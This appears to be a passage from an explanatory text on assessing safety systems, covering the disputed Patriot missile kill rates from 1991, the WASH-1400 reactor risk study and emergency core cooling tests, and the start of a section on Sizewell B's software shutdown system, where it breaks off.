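| February 1991 | 41 of 42 (98%) | "Intercepted", judged largely from first reports |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47 (96%) | "Intercepted", as before |
| May 1991 to February 1992 | About 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel (about 70% overall) | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it from the protected area |
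| April 1992 | About 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel (59% overall) | Much the same, after the army rescored each engagement |

President Bush gave the first of these figures in a speech at the factory of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). Early reports relied partly on a "probable kill" signal from the Patriot's computer, which meant only that the interceptor had exploded near the target's predicted position. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. Because the pellets spread out as they fly, each one is about 36 times less likely to hit a warhead six times as far away, but the computer would still report a probable kill.

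The army later scored each engagement, meaning all the shots at one incoming missile, in one of three ways. Hildreth (1992) defines these in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study by the Congressional Research Service. A "warhead kill" meant that the Patriot had made the warhead explode, burn up or become a dud. A "mission kill" meant that the Patriot had diverted the incoming missile and no significant damage followed in the defended area. "No kill" meant a full explosion on the ground with significant damage. By April 1992 the army counted 22 engagements as warhead kills, 4 as mission kills and 18 as no kill. In two of the mission kills, the warhead had exploded only weakly.

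These definitions are reasonable, but the army seldom had the evidence to apply them. In most cases it treated a lack of reported damage as proof that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the incoming missile might have been heading for open or thinly populated land, where an explosion could easily go unreported. Some warheads were also duds, including one that landed in Israel before the Patriots arrived there.

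### Auditing the army's evidence

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the 70% claim to two documents. Davis (1992) testified in *Operation Desert Storm* that one was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which some crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The official who kept it said he had never meant it as an analysis of performance. The other was a draft damage survey by a single engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered only about a third of the engagements there. He reached the craters days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled them in and removed the debris. A fuel tank in one photograph was misidentified as a warhead that a Patriot had disabled.

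The army dropped the spreadsheet, gathered more records and produced the April 1992 figures. It said it had high confidence in warhead kills for only 25% of engagements, or about 11. GAO checked those 11 and found strong evidence for about 4, or 9% of all engagements. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a September report with the same main title as the testimony, gives examples of such evidence: a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing that a missile slowed sharply amid new debris. For the rest of the 11, or 16% of all engagements, the evidence was mainly computer data and a lack of reported damage.

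The 9% measures the quality of the records, although people often quote it as the Patriot's success rate. The Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof. GAO concluded that the data could not show how well the system had performed.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) was harsher. It found little evidence that the Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds, and concluded that officials and Raytheon had misled the public, though many of them probably did not know that their claims were false. The committee also reported strong evidence of a kill in only 9% of engagements. Its investigation drew heavily on GAO, so this is not a second, independent estimate. Hildreth reviewed the army's earlier assessment and found only one claimed kill with credible evidence at every step.

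Israeli evidence is more independent, although Israel has not published its studies. Israeli teams examined impact sites soon after each attack. Moshe Arens, the defence minister during the war, and the chief of staff later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. That is at most about 6% of the roughly 16 engagements there, compared with the US Army's estimate of 40%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of success, since one Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

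### What the news cameras recorded

In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead used footage from television crews, who often filmed from hotel roofs. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. That seems far too coarse for judging whether pellets came within 10 metres, so Lewis and Postol looked only for misses so large that the coarseness did not matter.

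They measured how far the Scud appeared to move between frames. Call this distance J. They then found the first frame that showed the Patriot's fireball and measured the gap between the fireball and the warhead as a multiple N of J. The interceptor might have exploded just after the previous frame, so the Scud could have travelled up to one J since the explosion. The true miss distance was therefore at least

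J × (N − 1).

A shot counted as a clear miss only if N was 3 or more. If J is 70 metres, that means a miss of at least 140 metres. Filming at an angle makes distances look shorter, so the true miss would be larger. Of the 32 shots measured this way, 24 were clear misses. In all of the other 8, the fireball covered the warhead, so the shot might have worked.

For those 8 shots, Lewis and Postol concluded that the warhead had survived and exploded if a fast object came out of the fireball, fell to the ground and produced a bright flash. They also used mainly flashes and ground damage to score some engagements in which the film did not show the interceptor and the Scud together. They found no warhead kills in the 29 engagements they scored, which were about two-thirds of the total. They counted 28 as failures, and the other might have been outside the defended area.

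If the filmed engagements were representative, 28 failures and no successes would put the Patriot's true success rate below about 10% at 95% confidence. But the cameras were mostly in cities and did not film a random sample. GAO's four strongest cases could all be among the unfilmed engagements.

### Objections to the video method

The army commissioned its White Sands test range to study the videos, and the study concluded that they were useless for judging the Patriot. Sullivan and colleagues called the study cursory. It had relied almost entirely on edited news broadcasts, while Lewis and Postol had obtained uncut tapes where they could.

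Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, told Congress that news video would nearly always show a successful Patriot exploding behind its target, because the Scud would have moved on before the next frame. He was right, but this effect explains a gap of at most one J, and Lewis and Postol required three. Another objection was that a flat picture cannot show the true distance between two objects. It can still show a minimum distance, and the method needs only that. If the camera were directly in the Scud's path, J would be close to zero, but a warhead inside a fireball would then stay hidden for several frames, and Lewis and Postol would have counted the shot as a possible kill.

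It was harder to rule out that they had followed the wrong object, since a burning piece of the missile's body might have been visible while the warhead was not. Sullivan and colleagues tested this using the time each object would take to fall. From about 11 km, a warhead takes roughly 10 seconds, and an empty fuel tank or a piece of the body takes 25 to 50 seconds. The objects in a sample of the films took 11.8 seconds on average. This is good evidence that they were warheads, although one of the review's six authors, O'Dean Judd, still had reservations.

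The flashes on the ground matter most. Zimmerman suggested they could come from leftover fuel or the impact of a dud. But the army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged, so nearly every other warhead that reached the ground must have exploded. In the films that followed both the interceptor and the Scud, one of the three duds fell without a flash, and nine other objects tracked to the ground all produced flashes.

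Raytheon's supporters also pointed out that crews fired about three interceptors at each Scud, so two-thirds of the shots would miss even if every Scud were intercepted. This is a fair criticism of using the single-shot miss rate, but it does not explain the 28 failed engagements.

Sullivan and colleagues concluded that the video results and the army's figures could not both be right. Without one uncertain case and two possible duplicates, Lewis and Postol still had 26 failures, while the army admitted only 18 in all 44 engagements. Counting only the cases with a flash or extensive damage leaves 19 failures, one more than the army admitted, even if the other 25 engagements all succeeded. If each of those 25 had an independent 59% chance of success, the army's own rate, the chance that all succeeded is about 2 in a million. The strict contradiction disappears if two of the 19 were warheads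 that the army counted as successfully diverted, but then 24 of the other 25 engagements would have to be successes.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) replied in their *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, which the journal did not fully peer review. Stein was a Raytheon engineer. They argued that almost nothing could count as a success under Lewis and Postol's criteria, and that only 8 of the 29 scores rested on extensive ground damage. The first point has some merit. Lewis and Postol scored the dud they had on film as a failure, although a Patriot had visibly hit the missile, because they doubted that pellets could disable the fuse without setting off the explosive. As for the second point, without the flashes as evidence of explosions, only those 8 failures remain, which is easily consistent with the army's figures. But no one has offered another explanation for the flashes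 that fits the fall times and the small number of duds.

Sullivan and colleagues did not take their own measurements from the tapes, and they accepted that someone else might score a few engagements differently. They thought such differences were extremely unlikely to change the finding that the Patriot had performed very poorly. They seem to be right, and the Patriot probably destroyed between none and a handful of warheads. The army could have narrowed this range by releasing its score for each Scud, which anyone could have compared with the film. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to carry out a joint study using the army's secret data, but the Pentagon replied that another review would add little, and the official figure remained 59%.

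The army's scoring team came from the office that ran the Patriot programme and from Raytheon, which had received $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. Sullivan and colleagues recommended that a weapon's developers never be the only people to judge its performance. They also proposed sending technical staff to war with each new system solely to collect data, because crews under attack have more urgent tasks.

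### Interceptions, kills and damage avoided

"The Patriot stopped the missile" can mean that the interceptor hit the missile or exploded near it, that it destroyed the warhead, or that it made people on the ground safer. In at least two of the filmed engagements, a Patriot visibly hit a Scud whose warhead then exploded on the ground. Destroying the warhead does not guarantee safety, because the rest of the missile still falls. The army described the Scud's fuel tank as capable of causing significant damage but left such damage out of its assessment.

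Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, argued that something must have been stopping the Scuds, because dozens had fallen in populated areas without the devastation that their warheads should have caused. But judging how much damage a defence prevented requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. A rough comparison is possible for Israel, because Iraq attacked it both before and after the Patriots arrived. Postol found that damage was greater after they arrived. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the Patriots made things worse, but it is difficult to reconcile with a 96% success rate. Three other physicists later supported his result with more detailed data.

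### Choosing the denominator

A success rate also depends on what its author divides by. The army's 26 claimed successes give several different rates:

| Divided by | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scuds the Patriot should have stopped | 44 | 59% |
| All missiles Iraq launched | 81 | 32% |
| Interceptors fired at Scuds | 87 | 30% |
| All interceptors fired | 158 | 16% |

The last two rows differ because crews fired about 47 interceptors at debris and 24 by accident, according to the notes in *Video evidence on the effectiveness of patriot during the 1991 gulf war*. Those wasted shots matter much more to a commander who may run out of interceptors than to someone living in the target city.

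The 44 includes a Scud that no Patriot fired at, which the army scored as a failure. It hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the battery's computer had been running for over 100 hours, and that a small calculation error had grown over that time until the radar searched in the wrong place. Counting only the missiles that Patriots fired at would have excluded the deadliest failure of the war.

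The same problem returned in the 2003 Iraq war, when the army claimed a perfect record. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reported that the army's own study listed nine interceptions and 23 Iraqi launches. That is a rate of 39%, which understates Patriot's performance because at least one of the Iraqi missiles exploded on its own soon after launch.

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and fires only at those heading towards people or important sites. Its claimed success rate is 80 to 90% of the rockets it engages, or about 40 to 45% of those launched. The lower figure understates its value because it includes rockets that would land harmlessly, while the higher one leaves out dangerous rockets that the system misjudged or could not reach. Suppose that 50 of 100 rockets are heading for a town, and the defence engages 45 of them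 and destroys 40. It has stopped 89% of the rockets it engaged and 40% of those launched, but the townspeople care most about the share of dangerous rockets it stopped, which is 80%.

### Iran's attacks on Israel

In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel announced that it and its allies had intercepted 99% of them. American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed at launch or in flight, and that at least nine had hit Israeli air bases. If so, the defenders intercepted at most about 78% of everything launched, since the failed missiles were not intercepted. They intercepted at most about 85% of the ballistic missiles that arrived, which were the hardest targets. The 99% figure is closer to a measure of harm avoided, though it is slightly too high even for that.

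Israel reported a similar rate, 86%, for the roughly 550 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in June 2025. Israel does not try to stop missiles heading for open ground, so this is best read as a share of those it tried to intercept. More than 30 struck populated areas. Israeli censors restrict reports of hits on military sites, and researchers at Oregon State University later found signs in satellite radar data of strikes on five bases, none of which Israel had announced. The true rate may be somewhat lower, but these defences clearly did far better than the Patriot in 1991. A rate for the 2026 exchanges can be compared with the 86% only if it comes with separate counts of the missiles that failed on their own, those the defenders ignored, those they engaged and those that hit, including hits on military bases.

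## Emergency cooling and accident risk in nuclear reactors

The Patriot's effectiveness was hard to judge even after its use in a war. Engineers have had less evidence about emergency cooling in nuclear reactors, because no power reactor has ever had a sudden break of a main coolant pipe, the accident that designers treat as the hardest case for the system. Judgements about that accident rest on small experiments, calculation and argument. In the United States, the dispute began in the early 1970s over whether emergency cooling would work, and widened to how often a reactor's core would melt from any cause. Researchers can now compare estimates of how often cores melt with real accidents.

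### What emergency cooling has to do

A typical large American reactor of the time held about 100 tons of uranium in metal rods half an inch thick and 12 feet long, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Water flowing past the rods carries away their heat and sustains the chain reaction, so the reaction stops if the water escapes. But the radioactive fragments in the fuel go on producing heat, which nobody can switch off. This decay heat starts at 6% or 7% of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a large reactor.

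When a main pipe breaks, the hot, pressurised water mostly turns to steam and rushes out in well under a minute. The emergency core cooling system then has to refill the vessel, using tanks and pumps, and cover the fuel rods before they overheat. At around 1,200°C, the metal tubes around the fuel react quickly with steam, which produces more heat and leaves them brittle. If no water arrives, the fuel keeps heating up until it melts at about 2,800°C.

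Testing emergency cooling by breaking a main pipe on a working power reactor would probably ruin an expensive plant even if the cooling worked, and could contaminate the surrounding area if it failed. One success would also prove very little, since showing that the cooling fails no more than 1 time in 100 would take about 300 successes.

### The Semiscale tests and the hearings

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on computer programs to predict how emergency cooling would perform. Researchers at its testing station in Idaho developed such programs using a simulated reactor called Semiscale, according to the Idaho National Laboratory. In tests in 1970 and 1971, they heated a nine-inch core electrically, let the water escape through a simulated break and injected emergency coolant. About 90% of this coolant never reached the core. Steam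 pressure held it back, and it flowed around the core and out through the break.

Semiscale was a poor copy of a power reactor. A small vessel has a lot of hot wall for the amount of water in it, so more water boils, and the steam has only narrow passages to escape through. The result therefore did not show that a full-size system would fail, but it surprised the investigators, which was a good reason to distrust the calculations. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's history, the safety margins assumed for commercial systems had to come down, and the findings led the AEC to hold hearings.

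The hearings opened in January 1972. Four reactor manufacturers, 18 electricity companies, the AEC's regulatory staff and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups took part. Ford and Kendall, who led the coalition's technical case, pointed out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) that the board hearing the evidence consisted of AEC employees. Daniel Ford had studied economics at Harvard and was in his twenties, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, and Henry Kendall was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argued that nobody had checked the programs against a realistic test, and their questioning brought out similar doubts among the AEC's own experts.

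None of these parties was a fully independent assessor. The AEC promoted the nuclear industry, the manufacturers sold reactors, and the coalition wanted to slow the spread of nuclear power. Still, cross-examination probably exposed more of the disagreement inside the AEC than an official report would have.

### Pessimistic assumptions by law

In December 1973 the AEC announced new requirements. Licence applicants could still rely on calculation, but the rule limited the result and set many of the assumptions. The calculated temperature of the metal tubes could not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C). Applicants had to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard figures gave, and the most harmful single failure in the emergency equipment. They also had to count as lost all emergency water injected while the escaping steam might sweep it out of the vessel, which was slightly worse than what happened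 in Semiscale. Once a rod had dried out in this first stage of the accident, the calculation could not rely on water wetting it again before the stage ended, even if conditions seemed to allow it.

A conservative analysis of emergency cooling is meant to show that the outcome of an accident would be acceptable even if several uncertain quantities all turned out badly, not to predict what would happen. An assessor can accept the conclusion without knowing the true temperature, as long as each assumption is worse than reality. However, the analysis does not establish how large the margin is or how likely the pumps are to fail altogether. Pessimistic assumptions about one accident also give no protection against a different accident that nobody analysed.

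### The first test with nuclear fuel

Meanwhile, the Idaho researchers were building a small reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), to put through these accidents. Its completion date slipped to 1971, then 1972, then 1973 and beyond, partly because contractors could not get the main pump and heat exchangers on time. The first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel, L2-2, took place on 9 December 1978, five years after the AEC settled the rule. The reactor ran at 25 megawatts, half its full power and less than 1% of a large power reactor's.

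About seven seconds after the simulated break, water rewetted the rods throughout the core. The *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2* reported that this rewetting had not been predicted and that the measured peak temperatures were lower than predicted. A second analysis, *RELAP4/MOD6 predictions comparisons with LOFT LOCE L2-2 data*, found that the program had predicted the general behaviour of the water well. However, it had probably overestimated the flow through the break, which made the calculated flow through the core wrong and the calculated rod temperatures too high.

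The program had therefore erred on the safe side, on a point where the 1973 rule prohibited optimistic assumptions. This supports the rule more than the program, because a program that gets the flow wrong might underestimate the danger in another accident.

The measurements were also in doubt because the 186 thermometers welded to the outside of the rods might have acted as cooling fins and helped the water wet them. Separate experiments and later LOFT tests showed that the thermometers had only a minor effect. In one of the harder tests, L2-5, the main emergency water arrived late and the rods reached about 805°C before the water covered them again, within 70 seconds of the break. No rod burst, and the predicted peak temperature agreed very well with the measured one, although the program again missed some early wetting.

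In the large-break tests, temperatures stayed well below the legal limit. This is good evidence that the 1973 assumptions were pessimistic enough for this kind of accident, but it does not justify the AEC's earlier confidence in licensing reactors without such evidence. The tests also provide little information about how often pumps fail to start, and engineers still needed computer programs to extrapolate the results from a 50-megawatt reactor to one about 60 times as powerful.

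### An estimate for every kind of accident

The other question was how often a core would melt. An official study in 1957 estimated that a bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident, and they suggested something like one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes both estimates and records the AEC's admission that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

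In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioned a calculation of the risk of reactor accidents, later known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The AEC called it independent, but it paid Rasmussen as a consultant, employed the staff director, and hosted most of the work at its headquarters. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

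The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so the range was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. This estimate could not have come from operating experience, because American reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/p rule, that record supports only a rate below about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. Direct evidence for a rate of 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years for a hundred reactors.

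### How event trees and fault trees work

An event tree starts with something that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe, and works forward, splitting wherever a protective system might work or fail. Each path ends in an outcome. A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the splits. It starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. If any one fault is enough to cause the failure, analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. They multiply the probabilities when several faults must occur together, if the faults are independent.

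In a hypothetical reactor, a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The reactor has two emergency water lines, and either can cool the core alone. In each line, the pump fails to start on 6 demands in 1,000 and the valve sticks shut on 4 in 1,000, so the line fails on about 1 demand in 100. If the lines fail independently, both fail on about 1 demand in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each line's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a crew making the same maintenance mistake twice. The probability that both lines fail is then

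0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925. The first term is the common-cause failure and the second is coincidence. The table follows the accident to its end, on the further assumption that the containment building fails in one core melt out of ten.

| Event | Lines independent | With common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both lines fail when needed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
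| Core melts, per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 925,000 |
| Core melts and containment fails, per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 9 million |

The common cause makes a meltdown about eleven times more likely. If it accounted for 30% of failures instead of 10%, the risk would nearly triple. The risk estimate depends mostly on this share, which engineers seldom have enough data to measure.

### What the reviewers made of it

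The American Physical Society reviewed the 1974 draft first. In 1975, it reported that it had no confidence in the draft's absolute probabilities. It also found that the draft had badly underestimated delayed cancer deaths, mainly by leaving out most of the radiation that people would receive over the years from contaminated ground. The final version raised the estimates of these deaths.

Complaints continued, especially from Congressman Morris Udall, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a seven-member review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had taken no side. Lewis and two other members had also served on the American Physical Society's panel, so the two reviews were not entirely independent.

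In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the central estimate, the core-melt probability, was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range was too narrow, but could not say by how much. Lewis later explained this position on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

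The reviewers accepted more of the study's method than its critics had hoped. They considered event and fault trees sound in principle because they are only a way of applying logic. They also defended the use of expert judgement where data were missing, comparing it with betting odds on horses, which match race results remarkably well over time. This comparison works best for familiar equipment, and the reviewers advised extra caution for events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. They also examined the study's use of one standard curve, the log-normal, for nearly all its data, and thought it would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three.

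Their harshest criticism was of the treatment of common-cause failure. The study had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods are independent, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The study took these as lower and upper bounds and used the square root of their product:

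√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues called the procedure arbitrary. The lower bound was absurdly low, and there was no evidence that the true value lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds gives about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher than the logarithmic midpoint.

They preferred an estimate by the commission's staff that started from a real failure. A test at a German reactor had found its shutdown system, a job that software now shares at some plants, out of action. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would remain undiscovered for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of action at a given moment is roughly

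(1/659) × (2/52) = 0.00006.

This is four to five times the study's figure for the whole system. One failure is weak evidence, but the estimate includes any common causes of failure that were present in Germany.

Another weakness was that the study analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off that reduced the calculated risk from one type of accident tenfold, but many other reactors lacked one in 1975. A complex plant also has perhaps billions of possible accident sequences, so analysts must decide which to leave out. The group had not found any missing sequence that would double or triple the total risk, but some members had a nagging feeling that one would turn up. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show that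 the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

Some errors in the Reactor Safety Study made reactors look more dangerous. The study made little allowance for operators improvising in an emergency, and it adopted some of the regulators' usual pessimistic assumptions. It also added a tenth of the probability of each class of accident to the neighbouring classes, which raised the calculated risk for no good reason. An industry-side reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and could be too low by a factor of 4 at most. It still judged the study's error range to be too narrow by a factor of 13.

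### A fire that the trees left out

In March 1975, while the study was nearing completion, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly separate safety systems at once. Human error started the fire, and it did so much damage partly because cables that should have been kept apart were not. Seven of one reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only remaining water supply was a small pump meant for another purpose, but the crew repaired the valves in time.

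An analysis added to the study put the chance of a core melt, given such a fire, at about 1 in 300. It assumed that the last four valves had a constant chance of failure per hour and an average life equal to the observed five and a half hours, which implied a 63% chance of an earlier and more dangerous failure. In fact the valves worked by compressed air, and the crew had used up the supply. Lewis and colleagues compared the method to watching a car travel 250 miles on one tank of petrol and deducing a 15% chance that it will travel 500 on the next.

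They did not offer a better probability. They thought people had spent too much effort arguing about whether the fire was a near miss and too little learning from it. The study had not included fire among the important causes of accidents, and they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes or accidents started by human error contributed as little as the study claimed. They recommended dealing directly with the events that can disable many systems at once, and listed eight kinds, including fires, floods and tsunamis.

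### The summary, and the regulator's retreat

Few people read the technical volumes. The executive summary compared the risk from a hundred reactors with other dangers and put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. Its main charts counted only deaths soon after an accident. A later table showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. Lewis and colleagues judged that the summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse. They also found that the calculations were too hard to follow for outsiders to review them properly, and that some good criticisms of the draft had gone unanswered.

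When the study was published, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised it as a sound basis for saying that the risk was very low. On 18 January 1979, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It kept the method, allowing staff to use the trees to compare designs or find weak points, but did not let them make the study's probabilities the main basis of a decision.

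An error that affects every accident sequence equally changes the estimated total risk but not the ranking of the sequences. The study had traced the largest share of the meltdown risk in one of its two reactors to a faulty arrangement of valves, and by 1978 the owners of the reactors concerned had dealt with it. That was worth doing whether the true total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. The ranking is less reliable where common causes of failure matter, because they raise some risks far more than others.

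Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A routine fault shut down the reactor, a relief valve stuck open and water drained out through it. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the water level and cut back the flow. No large pipe had broken. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important contributors to risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had criticized the commission for not reflecting this in its priorities.

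The accident revived the study's reputation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses probabilistic assessment throughout its work, alongside engineering judgement. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, which fitted the study's prediction that most core melts would do little harm to the public. The accident fitted less well with the study's main estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. American reactors of the types studied had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a melt in that time. However, stopping the count just after an accident makes the record look worse than it is.

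### Counting the cores that melted

The longer record gives a fairer comparison, but analysts must decide what to count. Three accidents have destroyed or badly damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted. The table uses rounded totals for operating experience to date. In it, "water-cooled" means the two types the study covered, pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors.

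| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all power reactors | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 8% |
| Cores, all power reactors | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Not calculated |
| Accidents, water-cooled reactors | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 19% |
| Cores, water-cooled reactors | 4 | 16,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Not calculated |
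| Accidents, American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The last column treats accidents as independent. The three core melts at Fukushima were not independent of one another, so counting accidents is better for a statistical test than counting cores. However, counting cores is closer to the study's unit, the risk per reactor, and gives proper weight to a cause that destroys several at once. A wider definition that included smaller episodes of melted fuel, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rates and double the number of accidents in the first row, although none of these reactors was water-cooled.

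Every rate in the table is between two and a half and five times the study's central estimate, and none is beyond its stated upper limit of 1 in 4,000. The central figure was probably too low, but the record does not prove it, because one American accident in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. The industry-side reply, which put the risk about 12 times lower, fits the record less well. If it had been right, the chance of even one American core melt in that time would have been only 2% or 3%.

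Defenders of the study object that it did not analyse reactors like those at Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is clearly right for Chernobyl, whose reactor used graphite, could surge in power in a way that American reactors could not, and lacked a full containment building. The objection is weaker for Fukushima, whose reactors closely resembled the boiling-water reactor in the study. A tsunami there flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and the site was far more exposed to tsunamis than most American ones. But an estimate extended from two plants to a hundred was bound to miss some dangers specific to individual sites, and the flooding caused a common-cause failure of a kind on the review group's list.

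After Three Mile Island, American operators received better training and instruments, and owners modified their plants. If these changes made reactors safer, the 50-year average overstates today's risk. American water-cooled reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another melt. By the 3/p rule, that record supports a rate below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, but it is too short to confirm 1 in 20,000.

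## The computerised shutdown system at Sizewell B

The *Reactor Safety Study* could draw on failure records for pumps and valves, but British regulators had none for the software that shuts down Sizewell B. Nuclear Electric was building this pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk in the early 1990s. According to The Independent, it was Britain's first reactor with a computerised primary safety system.

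The Primary Protection System monitors quantities such as neutron levels and the positions of the control rods. If the readings show that the reactor is approaching a dangerous state, the system must shut it down and keep it safe afterwards. Four separate channels do the same calculations, and the system acts when any two indicate that action is needed.

A second system uses hard-wired switches instead of computers. According to a minister quoted in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the computers would protect against all faults and the second system only against the "less unlikely" ones. The computers would apparently have no automatic backup for the rarest faults.

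### Why the four channels can fail together

Extra channels protect well against worn-out parts. Suppose the electronics in each channel fail independently on 1 demand in 100. The shutdown fails only if at least three channels fail at once, which happens on about 4 demands in a million. But all four channels at Sizewell B run identical software, so if a particular emergency triggers a software fault, they all produce the same wrong output and voting can't correct it. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, found that common-cause failures, rather than random ones, limited the reliability they could claim.

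Successful tests also prove less about software than about most machinery. A beam that has held ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles readings of 9 and 10 correctly may still fail at 9.5. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) points out that this lack of continuity also makes the effects of a small change hard to predict. It reports the work of a study group that the government's nuclear safety advisers set up and two of the regulator's inspectors attended.

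Probability applies to software failures, though some software experts once argued otherwise because a program that fails on one set of inputs will fail on it every time. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are or when the reactor will produce them, and designers can misjudge which inputs are possible. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, and that software failed under launch conditions it was never designed to handle.

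### Good production and independent checks

The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, required Nuclear Electric to produce a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system was safe enough for its job. The inspectorate believed that no existing technique could predict whether software would meet a numerical target, so it used a special procedure for equipment whose technology rules out the usual proof. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister saying in October 1991 that the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing.

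Two bodies of evidence were required, one of which had to show that the software was well produced. For this, the developer had to follow the international standard for nuclear software, trace every function of the program to a written requirement, and have people other than the programmers verify the work. The programmers at Sizewell B also followed rules that banned constructions known to cause errors.

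The second part required people outside the development team to examine the finished product. Nuclear Electric organised this itself and, according to Littlewood and colleagues, put in about as much effort as the developer. Buyers of defence systems tended to spend only a few per cent of the development budget on such checks. Nuclear Electric wanted the reactor to open, so its assessors were independent of the supplier but not of the project, and only the inspectorate was fully independent.

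The two parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. Inspection can catch mistakes that even a careful developer makes in a particular program, and careful development can prevent mistakes that an inspector might miss.

### Checking the finished program

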